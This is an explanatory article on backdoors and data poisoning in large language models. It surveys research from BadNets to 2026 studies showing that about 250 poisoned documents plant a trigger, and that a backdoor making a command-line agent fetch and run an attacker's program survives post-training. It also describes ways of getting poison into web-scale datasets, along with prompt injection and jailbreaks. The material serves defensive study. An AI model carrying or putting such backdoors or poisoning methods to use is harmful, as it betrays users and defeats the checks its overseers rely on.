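# Backdoors in large language models and the security and privacy risks of using them

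## What is a backdoor in a language model, and how does it differ from other attacks?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. A trigger can be a word, a phrase, a format or a whole situation, such as a question about events after a certain date. Researchers call the triggered behaviour the payload. In experiments, payloads have included streams of gibberish, program code with security holes, and answers to requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Some researchers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

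Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies now connect them to mailboxes, internal files and command lines, so a hidden behaviour can affect those systems as well as the text the model writes.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the predictions. This is one reason backdoors are hard to find. A reviewer of ordinary software might spot a line such as "if this word appears, do that", but a model contains no such line.

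Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text that developers have gathered mostly from the web. There is too much of this text for people to check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

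Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of good example answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly during this stage.

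The developer then releases the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, alter and republish. A company that wants a customer-service bot often fine-tunes another developer's model on its own records, perhaps adds an adapter (a small file of extra weights), and runs the result on a third firm's servers. The deployed model's supply chain is everything it depends on, including data, the base model, adapters, software, hosting and packaging. The final user has to trust every supplier in that chain.

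In use, the model receives text from several sources. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes first, followed by the user's message. The software may add documents retrieved from a database or the web. If the model can also call tools, it is an agent. Its output becomes commands or emails, and the results return to it as further input. All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of text, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the decades-old flaw behind attacks on databases.

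### A model that sometimes answers in German

Suppose an assistant answers English questions in English unless the message contains the made-up word "florbix", in which case it answers in German. The word is the trigger and the German answer is the payload. This harmless example is invented, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a language switch of this kind in real models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

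How could such a rule get into the weights? The usual route is data poisoning: someone places chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's aim as a single minimisation over the weights θ:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ; θ), t)

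Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the desired one. The first sum runs over clean examples, each with its proper answer y. The second runs over poisoned examples, each with the trigger τ inserted and the proper answer replaced by the attacker's chosen output t. Training that makes both sums small produces a model that behaves normally on ordinary text and produces the payload when the text contains the trigger. The training procedure does not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

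Three measurements describe the result, and Souly and colleagues use all three. Say that a tester who knows the secret runs the German-switching model and counts:

- Of 500 prompts that contain "florbix", 480 get a German answer. The attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, is 480/500, or 96%.
- Of 2,000 prompts without the word, 1,996 get an English answer. The accuracy without the trigger (clean accuracy) is 99.8%.
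- Of 400 prompts with a near miss such as "florbit", 388 get an English answer. The near-trigger accuracy is 97%.

An attacker wants all three numbers to be high. A high third number helps keep the backdoor hidden, because if half of all near misses also produced German, a few typing errors would be enough to reveal it.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own definition of success. For text classifiers, Cheng and colleagues describe measuring how often triggered texts from other classes are assigned to the attacker's target class. For generated text, the test may be whether the output contains a set phrase, but a grader has to judge vaguer payloads, such as complying with a harmful request.

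Suppose a tester who does not know the trigger runs 10,000 ordinary questions through the model. If "florbix" appears in one real message in ten million, the chance that her test set contains it is about one in a thousand. If the word does appear once, her score drops from 99.80% to 99.79%, which she will attribute to noise. She could try to guess the trigger, but there are about eight billion seven-letter strings. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about three months, even if she already knew that the trigger had seven letters and that she should look for German output. More efficient searches exist, but the example shows why a good average score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard benchmarks on a model of 6.9 billion weights before and after planting their language switch, and no score changed by more than one percentage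 point.

### From software to images to text

The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means a covert way around a system's normal checks, such as a password that a programmer has written into the login code. The worry that a backdoor might be invisible is also old. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler (the program that turns readable source code into machine code) that would insert a backdoor into the login program and into every later version of itself, while its own source code looked clean. Someone who suspects a backdoor in ordinary software can at least rebuild it from inspected source code with trusted tools. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is to check the training data and train again, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

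Researchers applied the idea of a backdoor to neural networks in 2017, using image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it scores well on images the customer has held back. Gu and colleagues first considered using two networks, one that classifies images normally and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that chooses between their outputs. But the customer fixes the network's structure, so a dishonest trainer has to fit both jobs into the weights of a single network. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training data.

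Their first case was handwritten digit recognition. They added a small bright mark to one corner of the poisoned training images and labeled each digit as the next one up. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data, so it would have passed the customer's acceptance test. It gave the false label to more than 99% of marked images.

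In the second case, the network identified road signs. A sticker-sized trigger on the sign made it misclassify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

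They also retrained part of the American network on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. So the backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form, with the trigger lowering accuracy but no longer producing the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

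An attacker who does not control training can still plant a backdoor by poisoning the data, so a customer who trains a model in-house is still at risk. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. Against face-recognition systems with a training set of around 600,000 images, about 50 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%. One trigger was a pair of reading glasses, which would make the system mistake the wearer for a chosen person with access to the building. The paper also gave an early definition of the attack success rate, as the probability that an input carrying the trigger receives the attacker's label.

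Backdoors in text models came next. According to Cheng and colleagues, the old statistical language models had too few adjustable numbers to hold a backdoor, and neural networks that read text in sequence were the first that could. Pretrained models, which users download and fine-tune, then became prime targets. A stray word can spoil a sentence more easily than a changed pixel can spoil a photograph, so published attacks moved from inserted words to synonyms, sentence structure and writing style as triggers. Much of this work concerned classifiers, such as filters for abusive comments. With large language models the payload became free text, and with agents it can be an action.

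### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

Security specialists classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what it should) or availability (people can use the system when they need it). Vassilev and colleagues call the first category "privacy" and add a fourth, misuse, for attempts to get around the restrictions a model's owner has set. The table uses the three traditional categories.

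| | Who attacks | Stage | Access needed | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A supplier of data or models, or an insider | Planted in training, set off in use | Some training data, or the weights; later, a trigger in the input | Integrity; also confidentiality or availability, depending on the payload |
| Poisoning without a trigger | A supplier of data, or an insider | Training | Some training data | Integrity if the damage is narrow, availability if it is general |
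| Jailbreak | The user | Use | Ability to send messages | Integrity of the owner's restrictions (misuse) |
| Prompt injection | A third party whose text the model reads | Use | Control of a web page, email or document | Any of the three |
| Extraction of memorised text | Anyone who can query the model | Use, exploiting what training stored | Ability to send messages; sometimes the weights | Confidentiality |

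Poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. Older attacks on spam filters used poisoning without a trigger. The attackers padded spam with words common in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail too. Such broad damage shows up in the usual accuracy figures, whereas a backdoor is designed not to. Narrow poisoning is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted poisoning" for changed behaviour on particular queries, and include a model that summarises badly whenever a certain word occurs. By the definition used here, that word is a trigger and the model has a backdoor. A model that has learned one false claim about one company and repeats it to anyone who asks is better described as poisoned without a trigger, though the distinction is a matter of convention.

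A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A backdoor can have the same result, but an attacker plants it in the model beforehand, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness left by training that nobody tampered with. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction for images between their planted triggers and adversarial examples, which are slight alterations that fool a normally trained network. Backdoors and jailbreaks overlap when an attacker poisons the training data so that a chosen word makes the model comply with every request it would otherwise refuse.

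In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly to include instructions typed by the user.) The attack does not change the model's weights, so removing the material ends it, but a backdoor stays in the model across conversations. A backdoor's trigger may also arrive in a retrieved document, in which case the attacker needs no contact with the user.

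Memorisation is the storage of training text in a model's weights such that the model can reproduce it. It happens without an attacker, but becomes a security problem when someone extracts private text, such as a phone number or a letter. In a related attack, membership inference, an attacker uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data, without necessarily recovering any of that text. Memorised text works rather like a backdoor, since a few particular words can make the model produce a particular passage. But usually nobody chose those words as a trigger, and the person extracting the passage has to find them. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction works better when the attacker already knows more of the surrounding text.

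## Which problems did researchers call unsolved in 2024?

In 2024 several groups published lists of open questions about attacks on language models. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) published the longest, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which contains 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. It has over forty authors, most of them at universities. They called a challenge foundational if leaving it unsolved would make it very hard to assure anyone that a model is safe. Among these, they favoured challenges that were not speculative, were ready for research, and applied to current models or the next ones. They intended each question to be about the size of a graduate thesis, so the document is more a research programme for students than a ranking of dangers.

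Eighteen of the questions matter here. Six are about poisoning and backdoors, eleven about jailbreaks and prompt injection, and one about privacy.

### Six questions about backdoors

Anwar and colleagues began with pretraining. Researchers had shown in 2023 that someone could poison the training data of image models for $60 by editing public web content. Nobody had shown the same for a language model, but Anwar and colleagues thought the attack would probably work.

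Cost was the obstacle to measuring how much poisoned data an attack needs, because each amount tested requires pretraining a model again. Training the smallest Llama 2 model, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, took 184,320 hours of processor time, which Anwar and colleagues priced at about $300,000. Testing five amounts, each added either early or late in training, would take ten such runs and cost about $3 million. They suggested a cheaper experiment that adds poisoned data while continuing to train a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. It was still an open question whether this approximates pretraining well enough. They also wanted developers to add harmless poisoned examples to their own training data and check whether they took effect.

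Researchers also asked which stage of training is the most vulnerable. Post-training, too, uses data from partly untrusted sources, such as crowdworkers, and researchers had already poisoned two of its steps in experiments. Rando and Tramèr, who both worked on the agenda, had found that poisoning people's preferences between answers was considerably harder than poisoning the example answers used in fine-tuning. But when it worked, it gave the attacker a universal backdoor, which unlocks any harmful behaviour instead of corrupting a single task. Nobody knew whether a universal backdoor could enter at other stages, or whether a backdoor from an early stage would reliably survive the later ones. Survival matters because most people use models that have been through all the stages.

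The evidence on whether a model's size affects its vulnerability to backdoors was thin and conflicting. Wan and colleagues had poisoned example instructions and found larger models more vulnerable to backdoors in a particular task, but less vulnerable to universal ones. Rando and Tramèr saw no substantial difference between models of 7 and 13 billion weights, which is a narrow range to judge from. One group listed the question as open, but Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) treated it as more or less answered in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*. They cited newer analyses in which larger models were more susceptible, and wrote of a "scaling law" of data poisoning.

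Anwar and colleagues asked whether an attacker could install arbitrary harmful behaviour through out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses something from its training documents that the prompt does not repeat. Berglund and colleagues had trained a model on documents stating that an AI called Pangolin answers questions in German. When they asked the model to play the part of Pangolin, it wrote in German. Ordinary poisoning supplies examples of the trigger together with the payload, whereas these documents only described the behaviour. If descriptions are enough, a search of the training data for suspicious examples could miss the poison.

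Anwar and colleagues also asked about inputs other than plain English text. Developers were adding images and speech to language models, and researchers had already poisoned systems that generate pictures from text. Anwar and colleagues expected many of those attacks to work on the expanded language models with small changes. They also worried about rare languages and encodings (ways of rewriting text in other symbols). Jailbreaks had succeeded in both, perhaps because safety training hardly covers them, and a backdoor might go unnoticed there for the same reason.

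The last of the six questions was how to detect and remove a backdoor. It is hard to guarantee that a training set contains no poison, so users need a way to check the finished model. Most existing methods came from work on image classifiers. One approach generates many possible triggers and checks whether the model reacts to any of them, but a language model has an enormous range of possible inputs, as the "florbix" arithmetic showed. Another looks for compromised neurons. A third trains a separate classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, using either their responses to special inputs or all of their weights. Such a classifier could in principle catch any kind of backdoor, but nobody knew how well it would work on large models or on backdoors unlike those it was trained on.

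Removing backdoors also looked hard. Hubinger and colleagues had reported early in 2024 that standard safety training in most cases did little to remove a backdoor they had planted. Someone with access to the weights might also write a backdoor into them directly, without poisoned data. Researchers had done this to other neural networks, and such backdoors could be much harder to remove with standard defences. Anwar and colleagues knew of no demonstration on a large language model, although Liu and colleagues cited a method that plants a backdoor by editing a small fraction of the weights.

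### Privilege levels and privacy

Anwar and colleagues treated jailbreaks and prompt injection as versions of the same failure, in which one person trains or instructs a model not to do certain things and another writes an input that gets round the restriction. The most basic of their eleven questions on this topic is whether a model's input can have privilege levels.

Language models have no reliable equivalent of the privilege levels that stop a guest account on an ordinary computer from deleting the administrator's files. Because a model's whole input arrives as one sequence of text, any part can in principle influence every word of the output. A user may therefore override the operator's instructions or get the model to reveal them, and instructions in a stranger's web page may override the user's. The danger is greater with agents, because an attacker who takes control of one can run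 code or send data elsewhere.

Anwar and colleagues considered several possible fixes and had doubts about each. Developers could mark outside material with tags and train the model never to obey instructions that follow such a tag, but the training might not generalise reliably. They could also fine-tune the model to recognise attempts to hijack it, but jailbreaks still worked on models trained in a similar way against malicious requests.

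The programmer Simon Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models. A "planner" receives the user's instructions and never reads outside material. A "quarantined" model reads the material and stores its results under labels, which the planner can pass around without seeing what they contain. If a user wants to send her manager a summary of an email, the planner can request the summary and have it sent without reading the email. It was unclear in 2024 how well this would work and how much less useful it would make the system.

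Several of the other ten questions are about testing. Researchers measured the success of jailbreaks in different ways, as they did with backdoors: some looked for a set opening phrase of agreement, some trained a classifier, and some read the answers themselves. Automated searches for jailbreaks were also slow and unreliable, even when the searcher had the model's weights. This makes defences hard to judge, because one that survives a weak attack may not be good. In late 2023, simple measures such as rewording the input seemed to stop most attacks found by automated search. Anwar and colleagues wanted these measures tested by attackers who knew which defence they faced.

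Anwar and colleagues raised their question about privacy in a short passage on models that deal with several people at once. Suppose an office assistant has read an email in which an employee tells his manager that he is away for cancer treatment. A colleague asks the assistant why he is away, and its answer gives the reason. Most people would call this a serious breach of confidence, though the answer contains no address, account number or other detail that a filter for personal data would normally look for. Anwar and colleagues wrote that privacy in such settings had no good formal definition. They suggested, as a working goal, that a model should not pass information from one person to another unless a human would do so too. Models of the time often failed this test, and neither better prompts nor output filters brought their behaviour closer to people's. It remained unsolved how to make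 a model identify how sensitive a piece of information is in a given context.

This is a different problem from memorisation, because it concerns what people give a model while they use it.

### Risks along the supply chain

Anwar and colleagues wrote about poisoned data and altered weights, but a deployed model also depends on many other things. In *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) traced an application from the person who downloads it back to the store, the developer, the model and other software used to build it, and eventually the suppliers of data. They drew this chain as a graph and looked for paths by which an attacker near the source could harm the person at the end.

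The researchers identified 12 risks. Three arise when developers select, clean and label training data. Two are flaws in the frameworks and libraries for building models. Two more come from training, where some techniques weaken the finished model, and fine-tuning data can conflict with pretraining data and make the model lose earlier knowledge or defences. The remaining five come from the public hubs where developers download models, model compression, the other software in an application, user feedback that goes back into training, and uses that no test anticipated.

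Compression is one unsolved problem. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a model is safe as published and becomes vulnerable only after someone compresses it, so a careful test of the original would find nothing. User feedback is another problem, because the users a developer is supposed to protect also become a source of training data.

To show that researchers had neglected these risks, Hu and colleagues reviewed 59 papers from recent surveys. They found that 19 dealt only with the security of the model and 24 only with ChatGPT. They also criticized an earlier agenda, *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), for treating each component separately. That seems a little harsh, because Wang and colleagues define the supply chain as a network and list nine kinds of dependency within it, such as an application inheriting its model's flaws.

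Hu and colleagues identified the 12 risks by reasoning about a diagram and drawing on other people's experiments. They do not rank the risks or estimate how likely they are. Some, such as mislabelled data, are ordinary quality problems that can occur without an attacker. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look than as evidence of what attackers do.

### Surveys of backdoors and of security

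Two surveys from 2024 cover only backdoors. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Jia and colleagues, sorts attacks by how much of the model the attacker has to retrain: all the weights, a small added set, or none. The survey by Liu and colleagues, based partly on their conference tutorial that year, divides the literature into attacks, defences and detection.

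Both surveys use "backdoor" more broadly than the definition given earlier. They include attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged and put the trigger and its effect in the prompt, the worked examples or the documents that the model retrieves. Under the narrower definition, many of these are closer to prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because retraining or replacing the model does not remove a poisoned document.

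Three of the five main challenges that Zhao and colleagues name are about making better attacks: subtler triggers, attacks that leave the training labels correct, and attacks without retraining. They acknowledge that such a list could help attackers, but argue that publishing it also warns everyone else. The other two challenges are about defence. Existing defences tend to work against only one type of trigger. For example, ONION, a filter that flags words which make a sentence improbable, catches odd strings of characters but misses triggers that are whole sentences. Many defences are also designed on the assumption that the model has a backdoor. Applying them to every model wastes effort and may damage clean ones, so Zhao and colleagues want an efficient way to test for a backdoor first.

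Liu and colleagues were more concerned with realism. Researchers had mostly tested defences on small datasets for single tasks, with arbitrary amounts of poisoned data, whereas a real attacker might poison as little as 0.01% of a dataset collected from the web. Many defences also require access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial service such as ChatGPT do not have. They asked how such users could detect or neutralise a backdoor without that access. They also pointed out that researchers had studied attacks on the newer stages of training much more than defences for those stages, and that someone attacking a text generator can have many goals besides producing a wrong label.

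*A survey on large language model (LLM) security and privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) sorted papers into "the good" (models that help security), "the bad" (models that help attackers) and "the ugly" (weaknesses of the models themselves). It found little practical research on extraction attacks that steal the model or its weights, partly because the models are so large and their details confidential, and it called for more work on safe fine-tuning. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) reviewed leaks of personal information, jailbreaks and data poisoning, and considered the risks in transport, education and healthcare.

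The lists agree most closely on the need for better detection. Anwar, Zhao, Liu and their colleagues all wanted a way to find a backdoor in a finished model without being told what to look for. The lists differ mainly because each group started with a different topic. For example, a survey of backdoor papers barely covers office assistants that reveal confidential information, and an overview of the supply chain doesn't explain why models follow instructions on web pages. Researchers have since tested several of these questions, including how much poisoned data a backdoor requires and whether anyone can find it before it is triggered. The table lists the main questions as they stood in 2024.

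| Open question in 2024 | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker poison pretraining, and how much poisoned text would it take? | Anwar and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Which stage of training is most vulnerable, and do backdoors survive the later stages? | Anwar and colleagues |
| Are larger models more vulnerable? | Anwar and colleagues |
| Can a mere description of a behaviour plant it in a model? | Anwar and colleagues |
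| Can backdoors enter through images, speech or encoded text? | Anwar and colleagues |
| How can a user detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger? | Anwar and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| What removes a backdoor once someone has found it? | Anwar and colleagues |
| Can a user without the weights detect or neutralise a backdoor? | Liu and colleagues |
| How do flaws in data, software and models spread along the supply chain? | Hu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
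| Can a model reliably put the system prompt above other text in its input? | Anwar and colleagues |
| Can a model judge what it may pass on, and to whom? | Anwar and colleagues |
| How practical is it to steal a model or its weights? | Yao and colleagues |

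## How much poisoned text does it take to plant a backdoor?

In the largest pretraining experiments so far, on models of up to 13 billion weights, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. It has taken far more to plant one that makes an agent run an attacker's command and still works after post-training. In both cases, the attacker first has to get the text into the training data.

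### How an attacker's text gets into training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to do this. The first works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, as many image collections are. Each person who uses such a list has to download the files, sometimes years after its compilers looked at them. In the meantime some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what people download from it. The $60 mentioned earlier would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

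The second way, which works on text, is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and almost every developer of language models trains on them. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when it is copied, and the copying follows a predictable schedule. By a conservative estimate, an attacker with good timing could alter 6.5% of the English Wikipedia in a snapshot.

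Both attacks are fairly easy to defend against. The compilers of a list can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that the downloading program rejects any file that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added fingerprints after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or give moderators time to review recent edits first. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

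Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, where an attacker might simply post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then put invented comments in place of the real ones and ran the pages through the software that prepared one open dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

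0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. This may underestimate the defences, because they posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection might stop many comments, and they tested only one set of filters. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the 250 documents in the experiments described next averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of gibberish. Such gibberish did not survive in their tests when a language model rewrote the web text before training, although about two-thirds of false claims did.

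### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Researchers used to describe an attacker's resources as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chat assistants with clean post-training data.

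The study tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, one each for producing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which may contain private instructions) and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor one product over another or state a falsehood as fact. After post-training, all but the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. It worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and some effect remained when the poison was only 0.001% of the data.

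A tenth of a percent of a large model's training data is a lot of text. A common rule of thumb, called "Chinchilla-optimal" training, is to use about 20 tokens for each weight. A model of 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens by this rule, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens. A model of 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be 6.5 million documents. If an attack required a fixed share of the training data, growth alone would make models safer, because an attacker would have to supply more documents to poison a larger model.

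Souly and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of model size. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

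The payload was again gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it in a pretrained model without any post-training. Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th of N tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as if each token were drawn from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly garbled.

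With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The arithmetic shows how little text this is:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

That is about a six-hundredth of the share Zhang and colleagues had assumed. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. So the same number of documents was enough even though their share of the data varied by a factor of more than 20.

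"Near-constant" in the paper's title describes the results for 500 documents better than those for 250. Anthropic, which did the research with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published graphs of both. With 500 documents, the final rise in perplexity was between about 355 and 460 at all four model sizes. With 250, it was about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others, so the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but nobody tested the numbers in between.

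The minimisation in the first section suggests why the amount of clean text matters so little. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them has little direct effect on what the model does when the trigger appears. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution of the poisoned text.

Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer. This seems right for an attacker who controls a known source. But an attacker who posts widely and hopes some of the text is included, as in the comment scenario, has to post more if the backdoor requires more documents.

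### Other payloads, and poison in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the switch from English to German, using the cheaper method that Anwar and colleagues had proposed in 2024. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point, with poison mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the poisoning rate.

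How the poison is spread does matter. A training program processes text in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch. In another test, the researchers gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poison, starting about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its original training. The backdoor took hold after four batches in each case, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen again did not matter. But four batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough when scattered through the data. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn a backdoor, in which case poison packed into a few batches is partly wasted. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one payload and to documents scattered through the data.

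The results were similar for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Reaching an 80% success rate took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

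For GPT-3.5 Turbo they fitted a formula to the success rate, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only about five. The constants are rounded and the formula gives lower counts than the experiments did, so it shows only the trend. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The learning rate, a setting that controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a much larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

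Further training weakened these backdoors. When the researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoors' success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They therefore did not claim to have shown a complete attack, from poisoned pretraining data to a finished assistant.

### A backdoor that runs commands

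In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to carry out a complete attack on an agent. (This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who studied the supply chain.) Their payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can replace the program at any time without changing the command.

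They built agents that turn requests into commands for a computer's command line. They pretrained three models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text each, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training had three stages, all with clean data. They first fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them command-line tasks and the rest general or safety examples. They then used preference training for safety, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The imagined attacker had no influence on post-training and did not know the format of the agent's conversations.

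The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can occur naturally in a request from someone who works there, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the poisoning. The researchers tested each kind on about 1,000 requests and ran each request 32 times.

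The table shows the results at the end of post-training for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model size (weights) | File path: at least one success in 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
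| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Post-training did little to weaken the backdoor in the largest model. With file paths as the trigger, the backdoor's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning it averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. After fine-tuning, the backdoor also worked with file paths that never appeared in the poisoned text, at a rate of 92.0%, compared with 92.2% for paths that did.

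Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models given command-line tasks without the trigger produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, since after pretraining the poisoned models of 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of them and the clean one 58.3%.

### One try or thirty-two

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a request as a success for the attacker if the command appears in any of 32 tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

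1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. A rate measured this way can look alarming even if any one request is fairly safe.

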